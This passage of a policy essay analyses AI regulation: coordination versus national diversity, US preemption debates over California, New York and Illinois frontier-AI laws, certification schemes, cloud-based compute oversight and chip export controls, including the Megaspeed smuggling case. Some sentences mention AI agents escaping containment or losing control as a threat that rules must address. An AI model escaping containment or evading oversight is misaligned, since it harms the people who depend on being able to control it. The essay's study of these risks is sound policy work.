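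Countries also have different problems to solve. Observer describes the United States as mainly concerned with who controls powerful AI, the EU with discrimination and other harm to people's rights, and Britain with whether existing regulators can cope. A rule that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Legal systems differ too. A detailed statute works best where courts can enforce it, while a country with slow courts and an able health regulator may protect patients better through licences.

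Diversity also reduces the risk that every country makes the same mistake. Suppose any AI rule has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. If the whole world adopts one rule, there is a 20% chance that everyone is exposed. If ten countries write their rules independently, the chance that all ten are flawed is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. On average, two of the ten will still have a flawed rule, but they can copy a better one from their neighbours.

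This argument fails when a flaw in one country endangers all the others. The chance that at least one of the ten independent rules is flawed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, compared with 20% for one common rule. If a single badly contained agent could cause worldwide damage, the ten rules would be much more dangerous than the common one. The benefit also shrinks if governments copy each other's laws, because they copy the flaws too. The laws on frontier models have some drafters in common, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

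Coordination has drawbacks that a government should weigh against these dangers. Negotiations take time and skilled officials, which small countries have the least of. An agreement that needs every country's consent may be only as strict as the least willing country will accept, and it is then hard to change. Governments may have to share test results they would rather keep secret. Coordination also worsens the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, because a premature worldwide rule would lock every country into the same ineffective measure.

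Countries can use technical standards to coordinate without a treaty, but United Nations University warns that these standards may reflect the priorities of a few actors if the bodies that write them lack broad representation. Sharma adds that such standards do not easily capture questions of fairness and fundamental rights, which depend on context. Countries could more easily share a test of whether an agent can escape from a sealed computer system than a test of whether hiring software is fair, because they disagree about what fairness requires.

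The case for letting countries set different rules is therefore strong for hiring software whose effects stay within one country, provided that the government publishes the results and job applicants can press for changes. The case is weak for rules on how companies contain their internal AI agents. Australians, for example, had no vote on the rules that governed OpenAI's tests in June, and they could not learn from a breach they had not heard about.

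## National minimum standards and limits on local rules

A national legislature can usually override regional rules, so a country can reduce the differences between them without negotiating a treaty. American politicians have argued since 2025 about whether to do this for AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried several ways to limit state regulation of AI.

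### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can choose how much room to leave the states:

- Floor preemption sets a national minimum and lets stricter state laws stand.
- Ceiling preemption bars states from going further than the national rule.
- A moratorium stops states from making or enforcing rules on a subject for a fixed time, whether or not there is a national rule.

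Suppose State A requires large AI developers to pay for an independent safety audit every year, and State B has no such rule. The table shows how many audits the law would require over six years.

| Federal law | Developer that sells in both states | Developer that sells only in State B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Floor: an audit at least every two years | 6 | 3 |
| Ceiling: an audit every two years, and states may not ask for more | 3 | 3 |
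| Three-year moratorium with no federal audit rule | 3, all in the last three years | 0 |

The floor changes nothing for a developer that sells in both states, because State A already requires more. It helps people who depend on a developer that avoids State A, and it would preserve some audits if State A repealed its law. The ceiling halves the number of audits for the developer that sells in both states, but it requires audits of the developer that avoids State A, which would otherwise have none. Under the moratorium, the developer that sells in both states has as many audits as under the ceiling, but no law requires any for the first three years, when a dangerous new model might appear.

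A floor is harder to apply when two rules differ in kind. If State A required an audit every three years and let auditors test the model itself, while federal law required one every two years that covered only paperwork, neither rule would be plainly stricter. A court would probably have to decide which was "more protective". The news site Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question about the floor Congress is now discussing.

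### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Much of the wording is the same in AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but they reserve most duties for "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's act does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

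| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 Jan 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Public report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
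| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
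| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each |

(CSIS gives the usual Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the text that the legislature sent to the governor gives 72 hours.)

None of these differences forces a developer to break one law to obey another. A developer could meet the main duties in all three states by writing one framework detailed enough for New York, reporting every critical incident within 72 hours and hiring an auditor once a year. It would still have to file papers with three authorities, register twice and pay two sets of fees, which is inconvenient but not a large cost for a company with revenues above $500 million.

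Law firms nevertheless describe the result in opposite ways. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds them very similar except for the Illinois audits. For frontier developers, Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the statutes better than "patchwork" does.

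A developer would also gain little by moving to another state. New York's act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so a company that moved from Manhattan to Texas would keep the same duties as long as it served New Yorkers.

#### Shared weaknesses

The three laws use nearly the same definitions, so New York and Illinois share the gap in California's reporting rules. Under all three, developers usually don't have to report a loss of control that injures nobody. California's lawmakers chose this limit deliberately. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they changed S.B. 53 so that some kinds of incident count only if they actually result in harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

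Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the main penalty sections apply only to large developers. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces California's penalty section, and the other two states' sections use almost the same words. A start-up that trained a very powerful model before earning much money could therefore fail to report an incident without facing those fines.

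#### How the states influenced each other

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* indicates. Earlier versions of both states' bills required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that lawmakers removed the requirement amid industry opposition. Illinois then passed a law that kept the requirement, so the history of these laws does not look like a simple race to the bottom.

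The Illinois audit checks only whether the developer complies with the act and follows its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. Even so, Illinois went further than two larger states that had already abandoned the idea of an audit.

California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Their legislatures have thus accepted the argument for a single rule within their states, though many state politicians reject that argument when Congress makes it for the whole country.

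### What the federal government has tried

Congress and the Trump administration have proposed both moratoriums and ceilings, and lately a floor.

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Ten-year ban | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against states and limits on some federal money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
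| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation to Congress |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Three-year override of laws on developing AI models | A discussion draft |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Some laws treated as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposed |
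| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No new state duties for developers in three areas | A bill before the House |
| 19 November 2026 | Revision of the FRONTIER Act | Floor preemption | An outline without full text |

Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. A state whose AI laws count as "onerous" also loses access to some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, objects that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not strictly claim that power, since the task force must still persuade a judge in each case. But the prospect of a lawsuit or a lost grant may discourage a small state from legislating.

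The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, made a different legal argument in a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the authority to preempt state law. In a policy statement, an agency explains to companies how it interprets the law, but a court could interpret that law differently.

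### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 act dealt more with how organisations use AI than with frontier models. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company xAI both sued to stop it.

On 14 May 2026, before any court had issued a final ruling in those suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A job applicant in Denver may now learn that an employer uses AI but have less assurance that anyone has tested it for bias.

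The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but they were not the only reason for the change. Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations, and the legislature had already postponed it once. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the executive order works, but it shows that a state can lower its standards while facing a federal lawsuit, even when Congress has not overridden state law.

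### From a ceiling to a floor in the FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress began as a much broader draft. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page version that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on the use of AI in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards.

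Residents of those states would have kept many of the same protections, but their legislatures could not have strengthened them for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum standards into a federal maximum.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate deployers and users, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases of AI.

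On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that replaces this clause with floor preemption. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

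Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours but did not require audits. If the federal law set a floor, the 72-hour deadline would replace California's existing 15-day one, and Illinois could keep its audit requirement. If it set a ceiling covering both subjects, California's residents would still gain the faster reports, but Illinois would lose its audit requirement.

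The three state laws include ways to reduce duplication with federal rules. In California and New York, a developer may follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state has designated the federal rule as at least equivalent. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if that law also required independent audits. A strong federal law could therefore simplify compliance even if it did not override state laws. None of the three acts accepts compliance with another state's law as a substitute, so a developer could have to pay for two audits if two states set different audit standards.

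### Arguments for and against overriding the states

Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. At a Washington panel on 1 December, he said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may lead some to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His best example came from online safety law, where some rules require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do so.

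This argument is weak against the frontier laws, which overlap heavily and largely spare small companies, but stronger against the many state laws on particular uses of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 14 states that passed laws this year on companion chatbots or similar products, eight under Republican control and six under Democratic control. If those laws define chatbots differently, a small company may need a lawyer to find out which apply to its product. But Congress could set common definitions, or resolve the conflict over age checks, without overriding state AI laws in general.

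CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the result depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. CCIA supplied those assumptions itself, and no independent estimate supports them. If the extra tax revenue were only a tenth as large, the total saving would fall to about $95 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it does not show the benefit of overriding the three frontier laws.

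The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. Companies have to comply only with the bills that passed, and a law on deepfakes in elections, for example, may not affect most companies.

Supporters of preemption also argue on democratic grounds that if a developer adopts California's or Illinois's rules everywhere, people in Texas live under rules made by legislators they did not elect. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer urged Congress to act before states imported "European-style" regulation. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They argue that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress and prevents states from burdening it excessively, even when Congress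 has not acted. Under their approach, states would police harmful uses within their borders.

Courts do not strike down a state law merely because it affects business elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork, although most of the farmers who had to change their methods were in other states. Congress could also pass its own AI safety law, which would give people in other states, such as Texas, rules made by representatives they elected. It could do this and still let states set stricter rules.

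State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, told the same panel that states can test approaches for Congress to build on. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also opposed a three-year preemption period, calling it "a lifetime in AI". His bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it earlier this year and plans to reintroduce it.

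The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Governors of both parties asked Congress for a national framework in which the federal government oversees national and international risks and states govern AI use in areas they already oversee.

The governors, Fiefia and the two a16z writers would all give Congress the leading role in matters of national scope. They still disagree about whether states may regulate frontier models until Congress acts, and whether states may go further than federal law once it does.

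Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, and to leave any remaining conflicts between state and federal law to the ordinary rules for resolving them. This would protect people in states that have passed no such protections. It would do less to resolve conflicts between two states' laws, such as those on age checks, unless Congress wrote a rule on the same subject. Copying state rules could also spread one state's mistake nationwide.

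Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a compromise. Congress would override state frontier AI laws only if its own law met certain minimum conditions, and only for the specific tasks that law covered, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. This seems the most reasonable way to limit state rules, because people would not lose a state protection before they had a federal one. The approach still depends on the federal authority having enough staff to do the work. If Congress later cut the authority's budget, states could not fill the gap.

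### The position in early December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws as a class. California's S.B. 53 is in force, and New York's act and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January. The executive order binds federal agencies, but everything else the administration or members of Congress have put forward is still a proposal.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Democrats would still normally need four Republican senators to bring a bill setting national minimum standards to a vote, and President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. At the December panel, Schruers expected some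 federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one within a year.

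## Rules tied to market access and computing power

A US federal law would not cover developers that work and sell elsewhere, and a strict one might give some American companies a reason to leave. Governments can make leaving pointless by tying safety duties to things a company cannot easily replace, such as its customers or the advanced chips it needs for training.

### Collecting a fine from a company abroad

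An extraterritorial rule binds companies abroad because of what they sell or cause inside the jurisdiction. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply this way, so a developer cannot escape them by moving its headquarters. It may still ignore them if no one can collect a fine from it. If a company refuses to pay, the regulator can try to seize its local assets, such as an office or bank account. Without local assets to seize, the regulator needs a foreign court's help, and courts have traditionally refused to collect other governments' penalties.

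In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for collecting billions of photographs of faces without consent. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the Netherlands or the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable.

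A fine has little effect on a company's decisions if nobody can collect it. A 5% yearly chance of a 30 million fine costs a company an average of 1.5 million a year, but only 150,000 if the regulator can collect just a tenth of what it imposes.

The EU AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a local representative, and South Korea requires the same of large foreign AI businesses. This gives the regulator someone to question, though the representative may not have the money to pay a fine.

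A regulator can shut a company out of its market even if the company has no local assets. It can order app stores, cloud companies and payment firms to stop serving the product, and those businesses usually do have local offices and bank accounts. But the threat of exclusion has little effect on a developer that gives its model away or earns almost nothing in that country. Small countries could solve the second problem by closing their markets together.

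### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out how a group of countries could do this. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries for how well they oversee AI developers. It would cover civilian AI only, because they expect agreement on military systems to take much longer. The scheme has four steps:

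1. The organisation writes minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses and inspects the companies.
3. The organisation audits the country. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

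Suppose a careful company in an uncertified country trains an excellent medical model. A hospital in a certified country could not buy it, and a foreign manufacturer could not build it into a scanner for sale there. The company's own precautions would not gain it market access, so it would have a reason to lobby its government for stricter oversight, although companies usually ask for the opposite. The scheme is weaker against a careless company in a certified country, which keeps its market access until its own regulator catches it.

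Certifying countries rather than companies also protects trade secrets. Inspectors who check a frontier model closely may learn how the developer trained it, and governments are unlikely to let an international body inspect their leading companies that closely. Under the proposal, only the home regulator sees the details. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, but the country would still impose any penalties.

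Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards might require developers to get a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, as would companies that use a lot of compute. The data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers. These figures are only examples, but 10²⁴ is a tenth of the EU's present threshold and would now cover far more than frontier models.

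International agreements often fail because punishing a rule-breaker also harms the country that imposes the punishment, so each government hopes that another will act. The proposal addresses this by requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law to be certified. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would find this version harder to launch, and that it might collapse if an important market left.

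They recommended that governments agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years later, governments have not created the organisation.

### Three precedents

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In all three, an international body audits countries, while others impose the consequences.

| | Aviation | Shipping | Money laundering |
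|---|---|---|---|
| International body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
| What it audits | How a country oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control | Whether a country applies the IMO's standards | A country's laws and how well its authorities use them |
| Who acts on a bad result | Countries that the airlines want to fly to | Ports that the ships want to enter | Banks, investors and other governments |
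| What a country risks | Bans on its airlines | Inspections, delays, detention or refusal of entry for its ships | A place on the "grey" or "black" list, with closer checks on its payments |

#### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't meet them. China and the EU have related policies, so an airline that wants to fly to the largest markets needs a competent regulator at home.

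Trager and colleagues cite the safety record as evidence that the system works. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But the American assessments began only in 1992 and ICAO's audit programme in 1999, when engines, radar and pilot training had already improved enormously. Flying became very safe, but the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

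After ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. An audit can therefore bring help as well as punishment, which matters for countries that want to regulate AI but lack the staff.

#### Shipping

The IMO cannot punish anyone, so shipping depends on port inspections, which let a country check ships whose owners have chosen a lenient flag. Economists who studied Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001 found that a ship had about 63% fewer deficiencies at its next inspection. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection tends to look better at the next. Even so, the Swedish figure is closer to a measured effect than the aviation figures are.

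Port inspectors rely on the flag state's reputation, but they also examine the ship itself. An AI regulator that copied them would have to test imported models, even those from certified countries.

#### Money laundering

By 2022, 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. This figure mainly measures whether countries have suitable laws and institutions. FATF acknowledged at the time that many countries still had trouble acting effectively, and Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

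Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country went on FATF's grey list. The risk of losing that much capital gives a finance minister a powerful reason to pass the laws FATF wants, but less reason to pursue difficult prosecutions once the country is off the list. Countries might treat AI certification the same way, passing a model law but hiring too few people to enforce it.

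#### How far the comparison holds

Tying safety standards to trade has some broader support. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

AI differs from all three precedents because a developer can deliver a model over the internet, whereas an aircraft has to land, a ship has to dock and a bank needs other banks to move money abroad. The big powers also share an interest in preventing plane crashes, but they agree much less about AI, and some might use the auditing body to learn about their rivals' technology.

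### Mutual recognition and the weakest certifier

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates. Companies don't have to repeat the same test in every market, and small countries can rely on laboratories they could not afford. The International Electrotechnical Commission, whose schemes cover electrical equipment, bars participating countries from duplicating tests, partly so that nobody can use repeat tests to obstruct imports.

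When countries recognise each other's certificates for AI models, there is a risk that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose ten countries have such an agreement. Nine of their certifiers would catch a dangerous flaw 90% of the time, but the tenth would catch it only 40% of the time. A developer that suspects its model has the flaw will apply to the tenth. This raises a flawed model's chance of approval from 10% to 60%, and approval opens all ten markets.

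A developer can get a flawed model approved by applying to several certifiers, even if all of them are equally good. If each of ten certifiers catches the flaw 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the developer can keep applying without disclosing earlier refusals, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In Europe, the companies that certify medical implants charge manufacturers fees, and a single certificate lets a manufacturer sell throughout the EU. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an artificial hip with dangerous design faults and found a certifier prepared to approve it. The EU has since tightened its rules for these certifiers. The AI Act relies on similar certifiers for some high-risk systems.

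Governments can limit the danger of recognising other countries' approvals by attaching conditions. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the requirements for them meet or exceed the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. In forestry, more than forty organisations certify wood under the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and one accreditation body oversees them all. An agreement on AI could also require developers to disclose earlier refusals of approval, and let a country suspend recognition quickly after a bad approval.

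The scheme that Trager and colleagues propose would rely on a form of mutual recognition, because each certified country would trust the others to supervise their own companies. Everyone's protection would then depend on the weakest regulator among the certified countries.

### Cloud providers as supervisors

A regulator that cannot watch a developer directly may be able to watch its computing power. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from a small number of cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes four roles for these providers:

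- As securers, they protect models and data from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they note who their large customers are and how much compute each one uses.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of what customers report to regulators, such as the compute used for a training run.
- As enforcers, they refuse or cut off customers who break the rules.

Other businesses already do similar work. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks must identify their customers and help stop illegal payments.

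#### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work from its billing records and basic technical data on how the chips are running, without reading the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that this information is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model, and to estimate the compute involved.

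Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips average 40% of that speed. The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The provider can estimate this total from the number of chips, the hours rented and a reasonable guess about efficiency.

From the same records, a cloud provider can tell a regulator that someone has probably trained a very large model, but not whether the model is safe. The records do not show what data the customer used or whether it tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and the provider would currently need the customer's code and data to check either. Further research on "confidential computing" might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

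A customer could also split the run in the example equally among four providers. Each would see less than 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and none would know that the total had crossed the EU's threshold. A regulator with records from all four could add them up if the customer had used its real name.

Many leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company, so the provider would be supervising itself or one of its most valuable partners. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that the rules cover computing that a company supplies to itself, but a regulator would still need independent inspections to trust the records.

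The paper also warns that AI work may move to jurisdictions with less oversight unless many countries adopt the scheme. Supervision in one country might then mainly shift the chips elsewhere. Foreign governments may hesitate to use American cloud services that report to Washington.

#### What governments have enacted since

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

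In January 2025, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which came fairly close to the export side of Trager and colleagues' proposal. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the rule let 18 allied countries import advanced chips without limit and gave most others a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of chip power, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country could get up to twice as much if its government made satisfactory security commitments. But the US never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

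The replacement deals with a gap in the existing controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but they apparently could rent them in nearby data centres. If that was lawful, it was a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, since the company trained the same model on the same chips and changed only their location.

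The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A supplier needs a US licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100 chips. At 40% efficiency, they would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese developer that stayed below the limit could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

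Several features of the rule resemble the roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*:

- Data centres have to find out who owns their customers. If one won't provide enough information, the supplier must assume that the sale is prohibited, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- The rule also covers an intermediary that trains or runs models for a restricted company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.
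- It can apply to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator needs authorisation if it later starts using them for a restricted customer.

However, the rule is meant to keep computing power from rival states. Access depends on who owns the customer, not on whether the customer tests its models. An American or French developer with no safety precautions can rent as many chips as it can afford. The US has therefore built much of what it would need to supervise AI through compute, but does not use it for AI safety.

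The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its export regulations. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority to regulate it, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale questions whether the department can impose every part of the rule without that legislation.

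US policy on selling the chips directly has been far less strict. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues cite. That is more than a thousand times the number a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Members of Congress now want to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House have voiced support.

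### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, is suspected of helping restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its current name in March 2023. Trade records show it has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to a CNN investigation in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

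Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports an allegation from a New York Times investigation that Megaspeed made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence would be evasion, but renting them out in Malaysia or Indonesia might have been lawful arbitrage at the time.

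| Claim | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies | Well supported by press reports, which name Alibaba as its largest customer |
| The renting broke US law | Disputed in general; US officials now say a 2023 rule already covered some such arrangements |
| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | Alleged but not established; Megaspeed says it complies with export controls |
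| Its Malaysian subsidiary re-exported chips | Under investigation; Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that they left the country |

US officials have confirmed the main steps of their investigation into Megaspeed. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. US and Singaporean officials then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed by mid-November. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

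CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five related companies on its Entity List. They now need a licence for US exports and will probably not get one. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, the official notice cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not name the chips or the recipients. The listing is not a finding of guilt. Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity, a person familiar with the matter told reporters. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

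Other cases have led to charges. Singapore has charged five people and six companies, not including Megaspeed, over servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The latest charges concern 917 servers that two companies bought from a third, Aperia International. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that US agencies say prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six separate smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Charges are not convictions, but they suggest that large-scale smuggling is a realistic worry whatever Megaspeed did.

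Such enforcement can also be slow. About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting, long enough to train several generations of models. After an inspection, investigators still have to find out where each chip is and who has used it. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, which should make smuggling easier to detect. Location checks would not detect renting, because a rented chip stays where it is.

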